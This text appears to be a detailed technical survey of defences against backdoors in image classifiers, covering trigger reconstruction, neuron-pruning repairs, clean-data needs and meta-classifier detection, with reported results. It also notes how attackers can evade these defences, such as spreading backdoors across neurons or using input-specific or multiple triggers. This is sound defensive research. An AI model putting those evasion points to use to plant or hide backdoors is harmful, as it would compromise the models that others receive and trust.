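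Wang and colleagues measured the overlap by taking the 1% of neurons that mattered most for the real trigger and the 1% that mattered most for the reconstructed one, then dividing the number in both groups by the number in at least one. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan Attack models. Pruning 30% of the neurons in the square-trigger model reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A recipient who tested the repair with only the reconstructed trigger would have thought it had largely succeeded.

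The search can also find a natural feature of the target class instead of the trigger. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding a wing-like shape.

### Ranking neurons by their largest activation

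Another way to use a reconstructed trigger is to measure a neuron's peak activation. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared three summaries of the activations in a network's last convolutional layer. The l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. Real and reconstructed triggers both raised the l-infinity norm the most.

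A small patch could plausibly have this effect. Suppose one channel produces a 6 × 6 grid that is zero except for a value of 30 where the patch sits, and another channel produces a 1 everywhere. The first channel has a lower average (0.83 against 1) but a peak thirty times as high.

The researchers pruned the neurons whose peak activation exceeded a threshold. They began at 32.3, the highest value they saw on clean pictures, and lowered the threshold step by step. Their test used AlexNet, German traffic signs and a small square trigger:

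| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success, real trigger | Attack success, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 96.9% | 81.6% | 74.4% |
| 7 | 95.2% | 48.4% | 40.9% |
| 6 | 91.4% | 43.0% | 35.9% |

This repair is weak. At a threshold of 7, nearly half the triggered signs were still classified as the attacker's class. Lowering the threshold to 6 reduced that share only slightly and lowered accuracy by almost four more points. Neural Cleanse did far better on the same dataset, though with a different network. A high peak may be a poor criterion because neurons that recognise ordinary signs can also fire strongly. Neural Cleanse avoids this by subtracting each neuron's response to the clean picture.

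### Stimulating neurons directly

Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) looks for suspicious neurons and then tries to reconstruct a trigger from them, whereas Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger first and then finds the neurons that respond to it. Liu, Lee and colleagues reasoned that a successful backdoor must compromise at least one neuron, and that setting this neuron's activation to the right level should make the model predict the target class whatever the picture shows.

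ABS runs one clean picture per class through the network. For each neuron, it varies the activation while holding the rest of the layer at its observed values, and records the output score for every class. In a ReLU network, the graph of each score against the activation is a line made of straight segments. Calculating the line exactly can take time proportional to N^k for k layers of N neurons, so ABS samples points instead, adding more where the line bends.

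A compromised neuron should raise the model's output for one class on every picture. ABS therefore finds the smallest rise for each class across the pictures, and scores the neuron by the gap between the largest and second largest of these values. Suppose neuron A raises "airplane" by at least 6 and "bird" by at least 5.5, while neuron B raises "airplane" by at least 5 and nothing else by more than 0.5. Neuron B scores 4.5 and A scores 0.5, so B is more suspicious, although A has a larger effect on "airplane". Neuron A probably represents something that airplanes and birds share.

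For each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, ABS searches for a small trigger that raises the neuron's activation without changing the rest of its layer. This is usually impossible for an ordinary neuron, because the same parts of a picture affect many neurons. ABS then pastes each reconstructed trigger onto clean pictures not used in the search. If a trigger makes the model assign an unusually large share of them to one class, ABS flags the model as infected.

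Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 infected models and 144 clean ones. In most of the infected models, the reconstructed trigger changed the predicted class of 90% to 100% of the pictures, and the lowest figure was 77%. The clean models usually scored much lower, but a few trained on CIFAR-10 reached 80%. In some of these, the supposed trigger looked like antlers and made the model classify other pictures as deer.

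The researchers also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection, without knowing whether any had a backdoor. A pattern that ABS found for one age classifier made it assign 88% of test pictures to ages 25 to 32, while none of the other fourteen age classifiers scored above 57%. The researchers call that age classifier "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". One gender classifier reached 86%, but other gender classifiers reached 83%, so its score is much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

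ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor, so an attacker can try to evade it by spreading the backdoor across several neurons. Liu, Lee and colleagues used three methods to train models with backdoors spread this way. ABS still detected them, but only after reconstructing triggers for 40 neurons per model instead of ten. The researchers did not rule out stronger attacks of this kind.

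### Large triggers

A large trigger weakens the outlier test because its mask isn't unusually small. If the last mask in the ten-class example had a size of 85 instead of 20, its anomaly index would be 1.9 and the model would pass. A faint pattern can have the same effect if it covers the whole picture. Blended into a 32 × 32 picture at a ratio of 0.2, it has a mask of size 205, compared with 16 for a solid 4 × 4 patch, although the search might find a smaller mask that also works.

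Wang and colleagues could detect white squares that covered up to about 19% of a traffic sign, 18% of a digit and 39% of a YouTube face. They explain that models with more classes usually need larger masks for their uninfected classes, so a larger trigger can still stand out. Liu, Lee and colleagues found a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse caught every infected model when the trigger covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of them when it covered 6%, and none beyond that. They were promoting a rival method, but natural features such as wings and antlers could also explain why small triggers stand out less in CIFAR-10 pictures than among digits.

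The number of clean pictures mattered too. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, with triggers of about 6%, Neural Cleanse caught 60% to 73% of the infected models when it had all 50,000 training pictures, but only 7% to 27% when it had one picture per class. With one picture per class, ABS's triggers misdirected an average of 98% to 100% of pictures. This is not strictly comparable with the Neural Cleanse figures, which are shares of models caught.

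### Triggers that change with the input

Neural Cleanse looks for a single mask and pattern, which cannot represent an input-specific trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers, each of which alters every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture. Neural Cleanse detected between 17% and 33% of the models backdoored with these filters, even with the full training set.

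ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a transformation of the picture that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of its neighbourhood. Its scores on the filtered pictures were between 90% and 100%. But the transformation has only one layer, and Liu, Lee and colleagues expect that more complex triggers could defeat it. Li and colleagues write that an attack with a different invisible pattern in each picture can bypass most existing defences.

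A backdoor whose trigger is hard to reconstruct isn't always hard to remove. In the test by Xu and Koffas, fine-pruning almost eliminated IAD, another input-specific attack.

### All-to-all attacks and multiple triggers

Like some other detectors, Neural Cleanse assumes a single target class, so an all-to-all attack may evade it. For class 4, it searches for a change that makes the model classify every digit as a 4, but the attacker's trigger has that effect only on 3s.

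Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor that affects only one class of input. By running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes and comparing the mask sizes, they found a backdoor that turned one digit into another. In principle, this method could also find an all-to-all backdoor, which would show up as ten small masks among the 90 pairs of digits, but they did not test such an attack.

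An attacker can also plant several ordinary backdoors with different targets. Each one adds another small mask, until small masks are no longer outliers. The test failed when more than 3 of the 10 digit classes, 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes or 24 of the 65 PubFig faces were targets. The reconstructions were still accurate, so a cautious recipient can skip the test and unlearn the reconstructed trigger for every class. When all 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

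Several triggers can also share one target. Wang and colleagues used nine squares in different positions on traffic signs as triggers for the same class. One round of detection and unlearning removed only one of these triggers, but three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

### Models with many classes

Neural Cleanse runs a search for every class. On the YouTube model, each search took 14.6 seconds, for a total of 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues write that a full analysis of the larger Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days. They then stopped all the searches early and completed them only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. This cut the time for the YouTube model to 1.3 hours and left its anomaly index almost unchanged.

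Searching every pair of classes multiplies the computing time by the number of classes, so searching the YouTube model would take about nine months without shortcuts. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the classes into groups to reduce the computation, but leave evaluating this to future work.

ABS searches for triggers only from its shortlisted neurons, so its scan time depends less on the number of classes and more on the size of the network. ABS took about five hours to scan a face network with 2,622 classes, while the full version of Neural Cleanse hadn't finished after 96 hours.

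### Later repairs

Some later methods still reconstruct triggers but are designed to interpret them better. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, which builds on the stimulation approach, compares features to tell complex injected triggers from natural ones. This addresses the problem that ABS had in clean models, where it mistook antlers for an injected trigger.

Other defences do not reconstruct the trigger. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) reports that backdoor neurons connect strongly to backdoor neurons in the previous layer, while clean neurons connect to them only weakly. A defender can calculate connection strength from the size of the weights between two channels, without knowing the trigger's size or shape.

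Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, take the trigger from the inputs that users send to the model. For each incoming picture, their method starts with 40 candidate rectangles and improves them over as many as 100 rounds. A rectangle u scores

1000 × flag(u) + 1000 × flips(u) − s(u)²/S.

Here flag(u) is 1 if covering the rectangle changes the model's answer and 0 otherwise. The term flips(u) is the share of ten clean pictures that, with the rectangle pasted onto them, the model assigns to the same class as the incoming picture. The rectangle's area is s(u) and the picture's area is S.

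The last term stops the method from choosing the whole picture. In a 32 × 32 picture, an 8 × 8 rectangle that passes the first test and changes nine of the ten clean pictures scores 1000 + 900 − 4 = 1,896. The whole picture would pass both tests perfectly but score only 2000 − 1024 = 976. If the best rectangle changes most of the clean pictures, the method treats it as a trigger.

The defender then pastes the trigger onto two clean pictures per class (86 pictures for the German traffic signs) and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels. In one variant, which doesn't need labels, the defender only passes the pictures through the network to update the averages and variances stored in its normalisation layers.

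The extracted trigger should resemble the real one more closely than a reconstruction does, since it comes from the attacker's input. But the method can't extract a trigger until someone uses it, so it can't help a recipient decide whether to accept a model. It also looks for a rectangle that sends different pictures to the same class, which suits patches but not all-to-all attacks.

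## How much clean data pruning needs, and methods that need less

Fine-pruning uses held-out clean data to rank neurons by their activity, to measure accuracy when deciding when to stop pruning, and to train the pruned network to restore lost accuracy. Only the ranking works without labels. A shortage of data causes a different problem in each step.

### Finding silent neurons

A neuron can look dormant because the clean set contains no inputs that activate it. If a neuron fires on 1 clean input in 500, the probability that it fires on none of N randomly chosen clean inputs is (1 − 1/500)^N.

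| Clean inputs | Chance of missing the neuron |
|---|---|
| 100 | 82% |
| 500 | 37% |
| 2,500 | 0.7% |

If none of the defender's clean inputs activates the neuron, it ranks at the bottom with the backdoor neurons and the defender prunes it. Pruning one such neuron does little harm, because it affects at most 0.2% of inputs. But 50 such neurons, each responding to different inputs, could affect up to 10% of inputs, and a set of 100 clean inputs would miss about 41 of them.

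Models with many classes are more prone to this problem. In a face network that recognises 1,283 people, a neuron that responds to only one of them may fire on fewer than one picture in a thousand. The number of clean pictures per class is therefore often more informative than the total.

When the clean set is small, some useful neurons stay inactive and can't be told apart from the backdoor neurons, which are inactive on clean inputs however many the defender tries. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* reports that the attack success rate after fine-pruning fluctuated widely with one image per class. According to the paper, this happens because so few images leave some normal neurons inactive and also weaken the fine-tuning.

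### Deciding when to stop

Suppose pruning really costs 4 points of clean accuracy, and every input it affects changes from right to wrong. The loss measured on N inputs then has a standard error of

√(0.04 × 0.96 / N).

That is about 2 points for 100 inputs, 0.9 for 500 and 0.3 for 5,000. With 100 inputs, the measured loss has a 23% chance of being 2 points or less, so a defender with a 4-point limit may well keep pruning.

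Pruning can also correct some mistakes, which makes the measurement noisier. If 7% of inputs change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the true loss is still 4 points, but the standard error for 100 inputs rises to about 3.1 points.

If a defender uses the same inputs to rank neurons and to check accuracy, the check can miss damage caused by pruning. Setting a neuron to zero has no effect on an input for which it was already zero, so the defender in the earlier example could prune all 41 overlooked neurons without seeing any loss of accuracy on the 100 inputs. Checking accuracy on a separate set of inputs avoids this.

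More data doesn't help if the ranking puts the wrong neurons first. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The researchers pruned the neurons with the lowest firing rates on clean inputs until accuracy had fallen by 4 points. The attack success rate didn't change in three tests, and the largest fall was 28 points, with a standard error of 27. The researchers attribute this to the backdoor using neurons that clean inputs also use. They did not fine-tune the pruned networks, although fine-tuning can change shared neurons.

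### Restoring accuracy

Fine-tuning needs the most data because it can change every weight. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so choosing which neurons to keep means setting far fewer values. With only a few pictures, fine-tuning can fit those pictures closely and still make the network worse on others.

### Clean data from another source

The calculations above assume that the clean inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, suggest that larger clean sets preserve accuracy better because their distribution is closer to that of the original data. This holds only if the defender draws the extra inputs from a similar source. If the defender photographs road signs only in daylight, neurons that respond to signs lit by headlights will look dormant, however many photographs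 the defender takes.

If the "clean" set contains the trigger, the stopping rule can protect the backdoor. Suppose 5% of the held-out inputs in the earlier eight-channel example contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. Measured accuracy starts at 95.2% because the attacker's label counts as correct on those inputs. It falls to 93.5% when the defender removes channel 3, then to 90.4% when they remove channel 4. The total loss is 4.8 points, so a defender with a 4-point limit puts channel 4 back, and the attack still succeeds 64% of the time.

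A higher share of triggered inputs also spoils the ranking. At 25%, the average activations of channels 3 and 4 rise to 0.73 and 0.85, above channel 6's 0.68, so the defender reaches the accuracy limit at channel 6 and never prunes the backdoor channels.

Fine-tuning on such data would reinforce the backdoor, whereas triggered inputs with correct labels would teach the network to ignore the trigger, as unlearning does.

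### Measured results with less data

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, compared repairs that used 5,000, 500 and 50 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. They infected ResNet-18 networks with six attacks: BadNets, a blended pattern, two clean-label attacks, and single-target and all-to-all versions of an input-specific attack. They trained the networks on 90% of the training set and took the clean pictures from the other 10%, so the clean pictures matched the training data as closely as a defender could hope.

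Before repair, the networks averaged 94.0% clean accuracy and a 97.6% attack success rate. The averages afterwards were as follows, with clean accuracy first and attack success second:

| Clean pictures | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87.1% / 2.1% | 86.7% / 2.2% |
| 500 | 90.5% / 12.4% | 92.0% / 21.3% |
| 50 | 88.9% / 43.6% | 90.4% / 34.2% |

In this test, the main problem with having less data was that backdoors survived. Clean accuracy was actually lowest with 5,000 pictures. Wu and Wang suspect that a network quickly fits a small set of pictures and then changes little, which preserves its original accuracy. Changing so little would also help preserve the backdoor.

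Fine-tuning on 50 pictures with twice the step size removed more of the backdoors but greatly reduced clean accuracy, to an average of 79.5%. For the all-to-all attack, clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 60.5%.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. With 50 pictures, fine-pruning reduced the success rates of the two clean-label attacks to 1.4% and 0.1%, but the blended attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time.

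*Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) reports that fine-tuning on 1% of the clean CIFAR-10 data barely weakened BadNets. Wu and Wang also fine-tuned on 1%, or 500 images, and reduced the attack's success rate to 11.7%, or to 3.0% with the larger step size. A small clean set is therefore not the only reason fine-tuning fails.

*NT-ML* (2025) compares several defences using 1%, 5% and 10% of the clean data. Results improved with more data, and the gap between the paper's own method and the others narrowed. Clean-label attacks caused most of the worst results.

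*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports the largest measured requirement for clean data. It tests a backdoor that can send inputs to any class the attacker chooses, using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. Removing the backdoor completely by fine-tuning, while losing no more than 2% accuracy, required about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 pictures. The paper notes that most victims couldn't check that many by hand. The test did not include pruning, so it doesn't establish how much data pruning would need.

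### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang's own method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), avoids fine-tuning. It looks for neurons that cause misclassifications when their weights change slightly.

For neuron k, let w_k be its weights, b_k its bias and h the outputs of the previous layer. ANP multiplies the weights by 1 + δ_k and the bias by 1 + ξ_k, so the neuron's output becomes

φ((1 + δ_k) w_k·h + (1 + ξ_k) b_k).

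The defender searches for the perturbations δ_k and ξ_k, each between −ε and ε, that most increase the network's error on clean pictures.

These changes can activate a dormant neuron without the trigger. Suppose a ReLU neuron has w·h = −1 and b = 0.5 on a clean picture. Their sum is −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the defender can change w·h to −0.6 and b to 0.7. The sum is then 0.1, so the neuron fires.

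Wu and Wang applied such perturbations to a clean network and to two infected ones. At every perturbation size, the infected networks made more mistakes than the clean one, and they assigned most of the misclassified pictures to the attacker's target class, while the clean network assigned most of its own to other classes. Wu and Wang concluded that the neurons most sensitive to perturbation are closely linked to the backdoor.

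To find these neurons, ANP gives each neuron a mask value m_k between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. The defender then solves

min over m of { α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }.

Here L is the error on the clean pictures, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's factor. The first term rewards accuracy on clean pictures, and the second rewards accuracy when an adversary perturbs the neurons, which favours lower mask values for sensitive neurons. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

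In practice the defender works through these steps:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean pictures and choose random perturbations between −ε and ε.
3. Move each perturbation by ε in the direction that increases the error, then cut it back to the permitted range.
4. Adjust the masks to reduce the combined error, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then prune every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold.

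Wu and Wang used ε = 0.4, α = 0.2, 2,000 repetitions and a threshold of 0.2. When they pruned a neuron, they removed its weights but kept its bias, to limit the harm to clean accuracy. Many networks normalise a neuron's output before passing it on, which can cancel the perturbations. In those networks, ANP instead perturbs the scale and shift applied after normalisation.

The results, averaged over the same six attacks, were:

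| Clean pictures | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93.5% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 500 | 92.5% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% |

With 500 pictures, ANP removed the backdoors and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. With 50, it still removed nearly all of them, but accuracy fell by 6.5 points, more than with fine-pruning. According to the paper, the attack success rate stayed below 5% even with 50 pictures, but its average for the blended attack is 5.7%, and the results varied widely between runs. For BadNets, the paper gives the same average and spread for 50 pictures as for 500, which may be a copying error.

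The perturbations are essential. When Wu and Wang trained the masks without them, no mask value came close to zero, and they could remove the backdoor only with a significant loss of accuracy. With the perturbations, pruning two neurons from the second convolutional layer of a small network for handwritten digits reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99.0%. Pruning only the fully connected layer was much less effective. After they removed 150 of its 512 neurons, the attack still succeeded 4.4% of the time and accuracy was 92.5%.

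ANP's weak point is its settings. Against the blended attack with 500 pictures, the success rate after repair depended on both the size of the perturbation and the number of steps used to find it:

| Steps | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 31.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 94.3%, so a recipient could not have used it to tell a good setting from a bad one. Wu and Wang suggest choosing settings on a known attack, such as BadNets, and then using them against unknown ones. This worked when they moved from BadNets to the blended attack, but the recipient must first have an infected model whose trigger they know. Settings also may not carry over to another network. MobileNet-V2 needed ε = 0.2 because the search failed at 0.4.

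### Reconstructive neuron pruning

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes RNP, a method that makes a network unlearn its ordinary task and then identifies which channels the network uses to relearn it. RNP also needs about 500 CIFAR-10 images.

The defender first trains the network's individual weights to increase its error on clean pictures, until its accuracy is close to random guessing. Because the pictures contain no triggers, this mostly damages the ordinary task and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The damaged network tends to assign every clean picture to the attacker's target class, which reveals that class to the defender.

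The defender then freezes the damaged weights and gives each channel a mask value between 0 and 1. They adjust the masks to reduce the error on the same pictures:

min over m of L(m ⊙ θ̂),

where θ̂ stands for the damaged weights. If the defender could change individual weights again, this step might simply reverse the first one. Scaling whole channels is a blunter tool, and Li, Lyu and colleagues find that it drives the masks of backdoor channels towards zero. The defender prunes those channels from the original, undamaged network, removing as many as possible before the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable.

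In one BadNets model, removing 41 neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.2% without a significant loss of accuracy. Li, Lyu and colleagues report that RNP did better than ANP against nine of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10.

RNP can greatly reduce accuracy when there are many classes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, tested it with 5% of the clean data. On Tiny-ImageNet, RNP reduced the success rate of all five attacks to zero, but average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 28.4%. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. Five per cent is 250 pictures per class for CIFAR-10 but 25 for Tiny-ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference.

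### Magnitude-based pruning

Li, Jiang and Yi look for channels that have large weights but contribute little to the ordinary task. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help reduce the error. A channel with large weights should therefore be helping to reduce the error, and if removing it barely affects clean accuracy, it may be serving a backdoor.

Their method, MNP, learns a mask m for each channel by minimising

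L(m ⊙ θ) + λ Σ m_k ‖θ_k‖,

where θ_k holds the weights of channel k and ‖θ_k‖ is their overall size. The second term penalises large channels, so a channel keeps a high mask value only if it reduces the error on clean pictures enough to justify its size.

This is enough for BadNets and WaNet, but some newer attacks produce backdoor channels with small weights, so MNP first weakens the clean task, much as RNP does, to make those channels stand out. In a separate step, it finds and protects the channels that matter most to clean accuracy. In the experiments, MNP then pruned 30 neurons from each model.

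Li, Jiang and Yi compared MNP with other pruning methods on ten attacks, using ResNet-18 and 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. These are the averages of their results for the individual attacks:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 84.4% | 60.2% |
| ANP | 89.9% | 14.3% |
| RNP | 91.1% | 5.8% |
| MNP | 92.2% | 4.0% |

MNP lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. The paper reports a drop of 2.2 points because its starting average is higher than its individual results imply. MNP did worst against DFST, an attack in which the attacker controls training, which still succeeded 20.4% of the time.

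In tests with 50 to 2,500 clean pictures, even 50 were sometimes enough to reduce attack success below 5%. Clean accuracy depended more on the amount of data, and with 500 pictures it fell by less than 3 points.

The number of training pictures the attacker poisoned also mattered, and a weaker backdoor made with fewer poisoned pictures can be harder to prune. With 5,000 poisoned pictures, MNP cut the success rate of an all-to-all attack from 91.4% to 1.0%. With 250, the success rate was 63.5% before pruning, and MNP cut it only to 44.4%.

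Dunnett and colleagues use a mask differently, to make two versions of the network. One keeps the parts that the mask preserves, and the inverse version keeps the parts it removes, which should contain the backdoor. The method looks for small changes to clean pictures that make the original network and the inverse version give the same wrong answer. It uses these altered pictures in place of triggered ones to train the mask. The researchers report that the method remains robust when clean data are limited.

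### Channel Lipschitz pruning

A defender can also rank channels without any pictures. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) look for channels that can react strongly to small changes in the input, reasoning that a small trigger must cause a large change somewhere in the network.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Calculating this exactly for a channel deep in a network is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound:

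‖w_k‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_{l−1}).

Here w_k holds the weights of channel k in layer l, and σ(W_i) is the largest factor by which layer i can amplify a change in its input. The later factors are the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues arrange the weights as a matrix and use its σ as the channel's score.

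Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) removes every channel that scores above μ + u·s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its layer and u is a number the defender chooses. Suppose 63 channels in a layer score 1 and one scores 4. With u = 3, the threshold is about 2.2, so CLP removes the outlier. But if eight of the 64 channels score 4, the mean and standard deviation rise, the threshold becomes about 4.4, and CLP removes none of them. An attacker might exploit this by spreading the backdoor across more channels.

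In Zheng and colleagues' BadNets model, the channels that changed most when the trigger appeared usually had unusually high scores. But results against other attacks vary. In Li, Jiang and Yi's test, CLP cut the success rate of seven of the ten attacks to about 10% or less, while the other three still succeeded 59% to 66% of the time. In Lin and colleagues' tests, CLP met their standard for success in only 2 of 16 cases, and BadNets still succeeded 77.5% of the time on CIFAR-10.

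CLP can also damage a model without the defender noticing. In one test by Lin and colleagues, on a CIFAR-100 network infected with WaNet, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 25.9% and the attack still succeeded 83.5% of the time. A few hundred clean pictures would have revealed such a large loss, but a defender with no data cannot measure it.

### Using random noise instead of clean data

Lin and colleagues' own method, OTBR, uses random noise with random labels. It requires neither clean pictures nor triggered ones.

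The defender trains a copy of the network to increase its error on the noise, then adds up how much each neuron's weights have changed:

change_k = ‖θ_k(after) − θ_k(before)‖₁.

Lin and colleagues observed that neurons that change a lot in this process also tend to change a lot when a network unlearns triggered pictures, so they prune the neurons with the largest changes. They do not derive this correlation from how backdoors work, and it does not fit easily with RNP's explanation that unlearning clean pictures leaves the backdoor largely intact.

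Pruning this way can severely reduce accuracy. Against the input-specific attack SSBA, it cut the attack success rate to 0.02% but left accuracy at 40.6%. Fine-tuning might restore some of the lost accuracy but would need clean data.

OTBR instead blends the pruned network with the original. Simply averaging the two brings back much of the backdoor, so OTBR first rearranges the pruned network's weights with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The cost of a move is the distance between two neurons' weights. The method directs most of the transported weight to the positions of the suspected backdoor neurons, filling them with material from neurons that survived pruning. The final weights are

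θ* = λ θ(transported) + (1 − λ) θ(original).

A larger λ weakens the backdoor more but gives up more accuracy. In a test on BadNets, values between 0.4 and 0.8 worked well.

Lin and colleagues tested OTBR on 16 combinations of attack and dataset. They counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate fell below 20% and accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
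|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 88.6% | 5.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.4% | 64.1% | 3.4% |

OTBR succeeded in all 16 cases, with an average accuracy loss of 3.0 points. The largest loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points, against SSBA. ANP, which had 5% of the clean data, succeeded in 10 cases and lost an average of 2.6 points.

These results are good evidence that a defender can remove many backdoors without clean data. But the researchers had test pictures to measure accuracy and attack success. A recipient with no pictures could run OTBR but couldn't tell whether it had lowered the model's accuracy by 1 point or 8.

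### CL-Guard

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses more clean data and loses less accuracy on CIFAR-10. It assumes the defender has 1% to 10% of the original training data. Its main tests use 10%, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures, ten times as many as in the main tests of ANP and MNP.

CL-Guard starts by identifying the neurons the model needs, rather than those it might have to remove. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's answers for individual clean pictures, then combines these estimates by class and across the whole model. The defender uses the combined estimates to select a critical set containing 60% of the neurons, switches off the others, and trains the network on clean data so that it depends more on the critical set.

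Switching off so many neurons lowers accuracy. To recover it, CL-Guard trains two networks. One uses only the critical neurons at first, while the other can use every neuron. They share their main layers but have separate final classifiers, and each learns partly from the other's outputs. During training, the method gradually adds useful weights back to the smaller network, which becomes the repaired model.

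The average results for the two datasets were:

| Dataset | Attacks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Range of attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.3% to 7.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9 | 57.2% | 52.5% | 0.1% to 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, CL-Guard lost almost no accuracy on average, although accuracy fell by 2.2 points for the blended attack and rose by 2.9 for WaNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lost 4.7 points. Xiao and colleagues argue that CL-Guard should withstand attackers who adapt to it, but none of the attacks in these two tests was designed to defeat it.

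### The same defence in different tests

Four of these papers tested fine-pruning and ANP against BadNets and a blended attack on CIFAR-10. Each cell in this table gives the attack success rate after repair, first for BadNets and then for the blended attack. If the amount of clean data were the main influence, these rates would fall from the top of the table to the bottom.

| Test | Clean pictures | Fine-pruning | ANP |
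|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 500 | 5.3% / 65.4% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| Li, Jiang and Yi | 500 | 25.3% / 76.4% | 1.1% / 0.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,500 | 57.1% / 99.3% | 5.9% / 84.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,000 | 1.0% / 5.6% | 86.2% / 95.8% |

ANP did best in the two tests with the least data. Fine-pruning did worst with 2,500 pictures and best with 5,000. The tests also differed in other ways. Wu and Wang poisoned 5% of the training pictures, while the others poisoned 10%, and the last two tests used a variant of ResNet-18. The results of those last two tests still differed sharply, even though both used the same network design and the default settings of BackdoorBench, a shared collection of attack and defence code.

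Xiao and colleagues' figures for ANP suggest a problem with its settings. Against BadNets, it reduced clean accuracy from 91.7% to 58.4% but left most of the backdoor in place, so it must have removed many useful neurons. Against another attack, TrojanNet, it changed neither accuracy nor attack success, as if it had removed nothing. With 5,000 clean pictures, a recipient would easily notice the lost accuracy in the BadNets case, but the TrojanNet result would look like a repair that hadn't reduced accuracy.

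## Training a meta-classifier to refuse infected models

A recipient who cannot repair a model, or cannot tell whether a repair has worked, can refuse it. Neural Cleanse and ABS test whether a model is infected by searching for a trigger, so they depend on assumptions about what triggers look like. A meta-classifier instead learns from shadow models, some clean and some deliberately infected.

Researchers had already used such classifiers to infer other hidden properties of a network, such as its design or whether a particular record was in its training data. In 2019 two groups applied the idea to backdoors. Xu and colleagues proposed Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), and Kolouri, Saha and colleagues proposed a similar method, ULP, in *Universal Litmus Patterns*. Researchers still compare their work with one or both methods in papers from 2025 and 2026, but MNTD does less well in these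 newer tests than in the original ones.

### The MNTD procedure

The defender needs only black-box access to the suspect model and a small set of clean data for the same task. The data doesn't have to come from the model's training set.

1. Choose a random backdoor, consisting of a trigger, a target class and a poisoning rate.
2. Add triggered copies of some of the clean data, labelled as the target class, and train a shadow model on the enlarged set. Choose a new random backdoor for each infected shadow model.
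3. Train clean shadow models on the unaltered data, starting each one from different random weights.
4. Feed the same queries to every shadow model and join each model's outputs into one long list.
5. Train a two-layer network to predict from this list whether a model is infected, and adjust the queries at the same time.
6. Feed the finished queries to the suspect model, and refuse it if the network's score is above a chosen threshold.

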